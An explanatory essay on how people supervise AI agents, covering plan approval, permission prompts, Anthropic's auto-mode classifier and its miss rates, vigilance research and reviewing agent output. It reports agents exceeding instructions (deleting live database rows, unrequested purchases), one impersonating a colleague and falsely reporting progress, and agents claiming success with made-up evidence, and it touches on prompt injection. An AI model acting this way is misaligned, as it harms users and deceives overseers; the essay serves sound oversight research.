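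Editing occasionally fixed one of the flawed plans. For a currency exchange, the agent had put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% and 13% in the two groups that could edit it. People also made good plans worse. The plan for setting an alarm was perfect, and the success rates were 95% and 89% without editing but 75% and 82% with it. Across all six errands, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans and made no significant difference to the results.

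The participants were poor at recognizing flawed plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit the currency plan, 89% and 80% trusted it to produce a correct outcome, though it never did. Being able to edit plans didn't make people better judges of them. In every group, about half of the judgements were right. Half of the original plans were correct, so people would have scored about the same by trusting every plan.

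That measure is rather harsh, though, because He and colleagues counted any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake. They did so even for the credit card errand, where the agent working alone got the right result from its imperfect plan 78% of the time. The currency exchange is better evidence of misplaced trust because that plan always failed unless someone changed it.

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. But the experiment couldn't show that seeing a plan raises trust, because it had no group that worked without one. Participants who could edit the plan were less confident in it than those who had to accept it, and they found the work more mentally demanding.

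Some of these results may not apply to current agents. The rule of one action per step was specific to the test software. The participants were also doing invented errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, whereas the manager knows her customers and has to deal with the outcome. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they don't trust every plan. But a better model may also write more convincing plans, and the remaining flaws could be harder to spot.

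The agent could fail even with a perfect plan. For a trip to Japan, it wrote a correct plan but then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 6% when people could influence neither the plan nor the run, and 23% when they could correct the agent's actions. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented these errors because they arose after planning.

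### Changing the plan during the run

In the study by He and colleagues, no one could revise the plan once the run had begun. One participant would have preferred to plan, test, observe and go back to planning. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientific researchers that allows this. The agent puts its plan into the researcher's document as a list of steps. She can edit the steps, assign them to herself or the agent, and run them one at a time, changing the rest of the plan when she sees what a step has produced.

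Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for a task from one of their own projects and an agent in an ordinary chat window for a comparable task. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for ease of steering, compared with 3 for the chat, and none rated Cocoa lower than the chat. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful their results were. Participants left most of the proposed steps unchanged, editing 28 of the 86 that they and the agent completed with Cocoa.

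Seven of them then used Cocoa in their own research for a week. In the lab they had assigned nearly everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially those requiring strategic decisions or original ideas. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, which nobody had done before.

The researchers were evidently comfortable working this way, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether the researchers' results were correct. The comparison with a chat window also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having a plan and how much from being able to change it midway. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a system with an editable plan would have been another strong comparison.

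I would therefore be wary of citing either experiment as proof that approval improves results. 

Editing a plan helped when people noticed the right fault, but they often missed it. The office manager should be more likely to notice it if she has the agent move fifty records first and checks how it handled the duplicates before settling the rest of the plan. She can then see some of the agent's guesses in real records while she can still undo them.

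### Whether planning saves supervision later

Many developers believe that planning saves more effort than it takes. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues collected, one developer reports that good plans let agents run "for days without interruption". Another claims that an agent can do the whole job in a single pass if the plan for the architecture and the tests is tight enough. Park and colleagues treat this as a strategy that developers use, and leave future studies to test whether more planning reduces later correction.

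The developers may be right about their own work, but their reports aren't enough to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the task. A developer who can specify a task fully in advance usually understands it well, so it might have needed little correction anyway. She may also supervise less after careful planning because she trusts the plan, whether or not the plan is good, which saves her effort but leaves the mistakes uncorrected.

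The timings from the Cocoa study suggest that planning may partly shift users' work from inspecting output to other activities. Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output with Cocoa and 54% with the chat, but with Cocoa they spent more of the session changing the agent's output and slightly more planning. Together, these activities took about 70% of the session with Cocoa and 75% with the chat. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes with both tools, so the timings can't show whether anyone would have finished a whole project sooner.

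In a fair test, researchers would give comparable developers the same tasks and randomly vary how long they spend planning. They would need to measure the total time and count the faults that other people find later, as well as the corrections during the run.

So far, the evidence supports only the claim that planning can spare the manager from correcting mistakes she could have foreseen, such as unwanted letters to customers. Planning helps much less with things she can learn only from the data. For example, her colleagues may have spent years typing delivery instructions into the field for a second phone number. The agent will come across this during the run and will guess what to do unless it asks or somebody stops it.

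## Approving actions one at a time

Permission prompts make an agent ask before it acts. If the agent is about to delete a table it has just copied, the manager sees the request first. But the requests keep coming, so nobody can start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges.

Nearly all such requests are harmless, so under management by consent the manager must notice a few dangerous requests in a long series of routine ones, usually while she has other work to do. Psychologists have studied such detection tasks since the 1940s, and little in their results suggests that she would do this one well.

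### Watching for something rare

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study radar operators, who seemed to miss more targets as their watch went on. In his clock test, published in 1948, a person watched a blank dial whose pointer jumped once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or once in 150 jumps, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the person had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 25% in the second, then got slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

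In signal detection theory, a watcher may miss a signal because her sensitivity is low, meaning she can't tell it from the background, or because her criterion is strict, meaning she wants more evidence before she reports anything. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell during a watch only if the task was fast and made people hold something in memory. In slower or simpler tasks, people mostly became more reluctant to report a signal.

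People also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered pictures, similar to airport X-rays, for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Repeated false alarms, and not only carelessness, may lead the manager to stop looking. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and she sees one with a suspicious feature that is 50 times as common in dangerous requests as in harmless ones. The chance that it is dangerous is still only about 5%. If *p* is that chance, *C* the harm from approving a dangerous request and *F* the harm from refusing a harmless one, she should refuse when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. Here that means refusing if *C* is more than about 20 times *F*,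 which is surely true if the request would destroy the customer records. But about 19 of every 20 such suspicions will be false alarms.

Mackworth's observers only had to watch. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that are closer to the manager's situation. A total of 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants in the first experiment steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some, the system handled the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%, while for others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. People with the consistent system noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for people with the alternating system. The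 gap opened after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, people only had to watch the engine gauges, and they caught nearly every fault regardless of how the system behaved. The faults were evidently easy to see, so people in the first experiment had probably shifted their attention to the tasks that needed it. Complacency here means checking automation less when it has usually been right. Someone with other work open on her screen has good reason to become complacent about an agent that has behaved well for weeks.

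### One dangerous prompt per tester

When Anthropic replaced permission prompts as the default in August 2026, it cited an experiment that put people in roughly this position. The company had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

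The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the language model that now does the checking, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline, which looks like a vigilance decrement, accounts for only a small part of the failure. Mackworth's observers missed about 15% of the signals at first, whereas the testers missed 83% from the start. The rarity of dangerous commands can't explain that either, because people searching for an object that appeared in only one picture out of a hundred missed it just 30% of the time. Complacency is a better explanation, since the testers had code to work on and nobody had told them to look out for dangerous commands. Some may also not have understood the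 command, or may not have cared what it did.

The results also raise doubts about keeping a person as a second check behind the classifier. The testers had stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, because approval prompts slow its product down. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

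The setting probably made the testers perform worse than ordinary users would. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a destructive command threatened nothing they valued, and they may have assumed the vendor had made the environment safe. An office manager whose only customer database is at stake has more reason to read each request before approving it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real requests are often harder to judge.

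Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when the prompt would appear. If fast workers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, their haste may explain some of the drop. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the testers couldn't recognize the danger or were just very reluctant to refuse.

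Anthropic's data from real use avoids the artificial setting, but it is harder to interpret. People approve 97% of permission prompts, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a person who read every word and cared only about safety would approve 99.9%.

People's settings are stronger evidence, because someone who has turned off approval requests can't be reading them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (instructions typed to the computer's operating system) run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Management by consent had therefore already stopped working for many users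 before the default changed.

The company also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept approving by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. Another language model graded the harm, and the comparison includes only flagged sessions.

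Surveys by outside researchers also suggest that inattention is common, though perhaps less so than in the experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

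However, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a group of testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or they are more careful with their own files than the testers were with the vendor's.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't significantly more careful about approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the rest. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues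 accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they can't show how many dangerous actions got through.

The closest independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a more encouraging result. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

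Based on the classical findings, we would expect Yan's participants to do better than Anthropic's testers, because seven in 18 isn't rare, supervising the agent was their only task, and they finished in about 11 minutes. The prompts also described each action in plain language. The two studies differ too much to tell which of these factors mattered most, and the actions weren't comparable. For instance, 30 of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is not very dangerous.

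Even a willing supervisor would struggle to approve actions one at a time for long. Yan's participants took about 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, an office manager would spend about 80 minutes approving a run of 600 actions.

### Why people argue with plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions. The gap may seem odd, since a plan takes longer to read and none of it has been carried out yet.

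One reason is that prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and displays of changed text give a reviewer the most information, and that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run, so the person would have to open the file to judge it properly.

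A plan is also written in terms that the person understands better than the agent does. The office manager may have no idea whether a database command is safe, but if the plan says "merge customers with the same surname and address", she can think of the two sisters who share a house and would be wrongly merged. If she objects to a plan, the agent will come back with a better one, whereas refusing a command may just hold up the work. In the earlier formula, *F* is lower for plans, so she should be quicker to refuse a plan than a command.

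Plans also often need changing. If about a third of them do, reading a plan is often useful, so people keep doing it. With approval prompts, they learn that reading is almost never useful. This difference probably explains an important part of the gap between how carefully people review plans and prompts, though nobody has tested it, for example by showing people plans that rarely need changes.

A high rejection rate doesn't mean people reject the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted a currency exchange plan that was certain to fail. Still, giving people something concrete to inspect may help with actions as well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected displays of changed code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These developers may simply have been more careful, but careful code review in general had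 no such association.

### The program that replaced the prompt

In the new arrangement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, users aren't asked to approve most actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can usually reverse them with version control software, which keeps earlier versions. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project.

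According to Anthropic, the classifier first makes a quick choice between allowing and blocking an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning before giving a final answer. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. A manager who reads the agent's explanation of what it's about to do could be persuaded in the same way.

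In a sample of 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Even at that rate, if one action in a thousand is dangerous, about five blocks in six would be false alarms. A person would soon ignore warnings that were wrong so often. Here the agent receives the warning and usually tries another way, so a false alarm does little harm. The classifier can therefore block actions on much weaker evidence of danger than a busy person could.

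Control returns to the person in a few cases. The agent may ask her to approve an action that the classifier has blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, or ends the run if it has no screen on which to show them. The classifier is also never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A person who wants one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

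Auto mode became the default on some plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version in which interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

How much the classifier misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's tests included invented attempts to leak data and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks designed to get past the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test, run in the spring, on 128 tasks with clear purposes but unclear limits.

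| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | Attempts to send private data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Attacks added to real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, experiment with testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases | Actions that went beyond the instructions | 17% |
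| Ji and colleagues | Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, so small differences between their results mean little. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. But the last figure is much higher, partly because 36.8% of the actions in that test were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Agents could sometimes do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

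Anthropic's real cases suggest why ambiguity is so difficult. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A user who reviews the action herself has an advantage because she knows what she meant. People do sometimes catch these mistakes, and some of the 52 cases were included because an employee refused the action.

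Outside critics have focused on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on those models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval. He noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that auto mode could catch an attack in which a program's testing instructions tell the agent to download a harmless-sounding tool that steals data.

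Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. This advice is sensible, but it returns the task to people whom the company has found to be bad at it. It can work only if such reviews are rare enough, and separate enough from other work, for the reviewer to give them full attention.

### Which form of supervision failed

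The August experiment is good evidence against relying on people to spot a rare dangerous command while they are busy with something else. The exact figure of 13.6% probably won't apply to people working on their own systems, but the surveys and the users' settings support the same conclusion. The classical findings do too, so this is one of the clearer cases in which old automation research predicted what happens with agents.

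Problems with approving actions one at a time are weak evidence against supervision in Sheridan's sense. Asking a person to approve every action puts her back inside the control loop, which supervisory control was supposed to leave to the machine. The operator of the MIT arm, for example, didn't approve each half turn of the nut.

Other forms of supervision need less vigilance. The manager can restrict what the agent can reach, so that a mistaken approval matters less. For this reason, Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for firmer limits, more visible behaviour or actions that people can undo.

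Deciding more in advance isn't a reliable remedy, though. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules before the run to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put most of the decisions off until the run. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and overall the group stopped only about 40% of unrequested actions.

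Showing people fewer and more suspicious requests is also not enough. For another 44 participants, a language model let eight of the actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who saw every action. Some may have approved an unrequested action because they wanted the result, such as a lounge pass.

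A classifier that looks for danger will let ordinary mistakes through. If the office manager's agent copies years of delivery instructions into the new system as phone numbers, it is doing the job she gave it, with her permission, and destroying nothing. The classifier would probably allow every step, so she would discover the mistake only if she watched the agent work or checked the result.

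## Watching an agent work and reviewing the result

To find delivery instructions among the phone numbers, the office manager can check the agent's work while it copies records, or check the new system after the agent finishes. If she checks during the copying, she has to decide how often. That decision is one of the few parts of supervisory control for which the classical researchers wrote equations.

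### How often to look

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders applied a theorem from communications engineering to people who watch dials. Under the theorem, a signal can be reconstructed from samples taken at twice its bandwidth, which is the highest frequency at which it varies. If a coolant temperature never goes up and down faster than once in ten minutes, an operator who reads the gauge every five minutes misses nothing. Senders gave people several dials that moved at different speeds. They looked more often at the faster dials, as the theorem implies, but looked at the slowest more than necessary and at the fastest too little.

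Senders's rule doesn't account for the time it takes to look. Sheridan added this in a 1970 article, *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*. A reading starts to go out of date as soon as the operator looks away, and her decisions get worse as it ages. But each new reading takes time she could spend on something else. The best interval balances that time against the harm from outdated readings.

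A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the manager's agent makes a mistake every ten minutes on average, and each minute that a mistake goes unnoticed adds a minute of repair work. A check takes her two minutes and reveals every mistake so far. If she checks every *T* minutes, a mistake goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. Let *a* be the rate at which unnoticed loss grows (0.1 per minute) and *C* the cost of a check (2 minutes). Her average cost per minute of the run is then

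*aT*/2 + *C*/*T*

The first term grows as she waits longer and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*a*), which is about 6.3 minutes. At that interval, she would spend 19 minutes of each hour checking and 19 minutes on repairs, for a total of 38. Checking every 3 minutes would raise the total to 49 minutes, and checking every 15 minutes would raise it to 53.

The formula works with a rough estimate of *a*. If she guesses four times too high or too low, *T* is wrong by a factor of two and the total cost rises by only a quarter. That may be good enough for a pump with a long maintenance record. With an agent, she may not know *a* to within a factor of a hundred, because it depends on the model, the state of the old database and how well she wrote the instructions. If the agent really makes one mistake in 1,000 minutes, she should look about once an hour, and looking every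 6.3 minutes would make the total cost five times as high as necessary.

The formula also assumes that the loss builds up gradually, as it does when the agent copies one record after another into the wrong field. But a single irreversible act can cause most of the loss. Suppose the agent decides to write to every customer and sends the letters half a minute later. If the manager checks every 6.3 minutes, she has about an 8% chance of checking during that half minute. For an even chance, she would have to start a check every minute, which is impossible because each check takes two minutes. No schedule of checks protects her from this, so she would have to withhold access to the mail system or require her approval for that one action.

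Senders's rule is no easier to apply, because an agent has no obvious bandwidth. A temperature has to pass through 80 degrees on its way from 70 to 90, but an agent can read tables for an hour and then delete one within a second.

### Where errors enter a run

The best evidence on when agents go wrong comes from coding. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 complete runs on 89 command-line tasks. The agents used seven models, three of them closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four with open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). The agents failed in 1,184 runs. For each failure, a language model drafted an account of what happened, then two people read the whole run and settled the labels.

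The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7, and by about step 12 it had reached the point after which it never recovered. But half of the failed runs showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16.

In 39% of the failed runs, the agent had no step in which to recover after the decisive error. In about a fifth, it could still have recovered more than ten steps later. These figures describe agents working on their own. A supervisor who noticed the error at step 14 could have stopped the run and started again, so she may have had longer than the agent to rescue the job, unless it had already sent the letters.

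Two other studies also found that errors enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly Magentic-One and AG2's CaptainAgent. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports 10,664 trials with nine models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. The first error came about a third of the way through. The models ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, and included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

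These fractions probably exaggerate how early the errors come. A failing agent often continues long after its error, and each extra step makes the error fall earlier as a fraction of the run. Only 18% of the failing agents that Zhao and colleagues studied stopped soon after the point of no return. Wang and colleagues also told their annotator, a language model, to look for the earliest fault that led to the failure. They have no figures on how well it agrees with human readers given the same instructions, although its answer was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the runs they could compare.

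The models are also a reason for caution. All of them are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, and most of Mittal's were small or outdated when the study appeared. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent the manager might use now would fail. The order of events may still apply to newer models, because a wrong assumption at the start of a job can do harm for the rest of it, whichever model makes it.

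If so, the manager should concentrate her checks near the start, when the agent is working out what the fields in the old database mean, rather than space them evenly. In Mittal's data, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last, but that isn't necessarily a reason to check late. One wrong balance can make later balances wrong too, so early errors may have caused at least some of the decline.

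### Why a failing run looks normal

A supervisor who checks an agent's work at the right moment can still miss a mistake if nothing visible indicates it. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a particular folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without producing an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. It wrote the pages without any errors, and the mistake became visible only at step 23, when a command to save the work reported that the folder wasn't the right kind.

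Someone watching steps 7 to 22 would have seen a competent agent writing web pages. Each step followed sensibly from the one before, but the agent was relying on a false belief that didn't appear in any of the steps. Unchecked false beliefs like this caused 31% of the failures, more than anything else. In another 15%, the agent ignored or forgot a requirement in its instructions. These failures can be just as hard to see, because a step that breaks a requirement looks odd only to someone who has the requirement in mind.

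Wang and colleagues give a stranger example, from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who looked in during those turns would have read an ordinary status message, and would have had to check who had received the question to find the fault.

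In 72% of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This is somewhat encouraging, since a careful human supervisor could have caught many of the errors by reading the record. But the annotator had the whole record and knew that the run had failed, while a manager checking halfway through has only part of the record and doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

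Zhao and colleagues tested how much harder the task is without hindsight. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of 600 runs, half of which had failed, and asked whether each run was already past recovery. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of the doomed runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It almost never flagged a run before the point of no return. Knowing the requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%.

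The manager knows what she asked for, so she has the more useful half of that information, and she may know things about her customers that aren't in any written requirement. Nobody has run the same test with people, so it isn't clear whether she would do better than 29%. Unless she paused the agent, she would also be reading much faster than she could check.

The earlier calculation changes a good deal if each check reveals an existing mistake only one time in three. The average mistake then goes unnoticed for two and a half intervals instead of half of one. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the best interval falls to 2.8 minutes, and checking and repairs take 85 minutes for every hour of the run, so she might as well move the records herself. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that she is equally likely to notice the mistake at every check, whereas someone who has accepted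 a wrong belief once will probably accept it again.

A supervisor can't see the end of a run any more clearly than the middle. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent used made-up evidence to claim success, usually after it could no longer succeed. The agent's lunchtime message telling the manager that all the records have moved may therefore be least reliable when the job has gone badly.

### Reviewing finished work

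The developers Park and colleagues studied had good reason to separate review and monitoring, which Sheridan had combined. A person who monitors has to notice a change in time to act on it. A reviewer has more time and the complete result, but no change or alarm will point her to a problem, so she has to think of what might be wrong and devise a check that would reveal it.

Reading the whole record is rarely practical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that took 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, and the answer was two city names.

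A reviewer who checks only the answer can miss a flawed method. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory that tests agents on analysing fruit fly behaviour. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its averages fell within the permitted range, so it passed. The researchers later found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with different flies.

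The most informative experiment on how well people review an agent's work is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, it had a fault that the checks didn't catch. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

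In the first round, participants fixed the hidden fault in 10 of 36 tasks, or 28%. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35, or 51%.

Few of the failures came from plain laziness. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, the participant did some checking beyond the required minimum. But in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, the participant examined a specific risk, and in 35 of these the check produced evidence of the fault. Five people then misread the evidence, and four who understood it didn't manage to repair the code. (Two more faults came to light in other ways.)

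One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Anyone can run that test in a few seconds, but they first have to think of checking refunds.

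Participants were usually confident even when they missed the fault, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, since they tended to catch the fault when they felt they had been more thorough than usual. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably indicate good reviewing. Participants who fixed the fault spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer can't judge a review by how busy the reviewer looks.

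Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that reviewers need to know the work they are reviewing, and that practice at delegating doesn't make up for a lack of that knowledge.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to other settings. The faults differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants had nothing at stake, as one of them said, and might have been more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the programs were very short, and two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which ought to have made people suspicious. Rarity explains some of the misses in vigilance experiments, but it can't explain these because faults were so common.

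### What reviewing costs the reviewer

Checking is also tiring, which reduces the benefit of delegation. An online review of *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people did three Python tasks, either without AI or with one of three kinds of coding assistant. People with an assistant worked faster, made fewer mistakes and found the work less demanding, but they also had to check and repair what it produced. Fan and colleagues measured this "verification load" with an index based on signs such as failed attempts, rewritten code, pauses and switches between windows. The index partly accounted for the increase in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

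So the same tool can make each task easier but a series of tasks more tiring. The assistants in the experiment weren't agents, however. They couldn't use tools or see a larger codebase, and most people used them for a single session. Someone reviewing an agent's work has more to read and took less part in writing it, so the load may well be heavier, but Fan and colleagues didn't measure that.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also describe a heavier review burden, with fatigue among the consequences. One participant often hears colleagues ask, "When do I do my own work?" Agents can produce code faster than before, but the people who approve it do not read any faster.

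The office manager can't inspect thousands of customer records either, so she will probably take a sample. Suppose the agent has moved 2,900 records and put text into the phone number field in 5% of them. If she opens 50 records at random, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If the agent has corrupted only three records, her chance is about 5%. Random samples are good for finding errors the agent makes often, but poor for finding isolated ones. For rare, serious errors, she should look where they are likely to be, for instance by reading all 60 merged pairs.

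Even then, she has to recognize an error when she sees it. "Leave with neighbour" in a phone number field is hard to miss, but she could overlook a mother's number on her daughter's record because it looks like any other phone number.

### What a display would have to show

A better display might help if reading everything takes too long and glancing reveals too little. Most agents already show a running log of their actions, and many show their plan or reasoning. According to Passi and Singh, designers tend to display what the software can easily supply, and a scrolling log does little to show that an agent has kept false information. Salerno and colleagues found that an agent's displayed reasoning isn't always easy for software practitioners to use.

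Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that let a person recognize a failure while there is still time to act on it. Their best example comes from the fly laboratory, where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked the analysis with a simple graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the labelling began.

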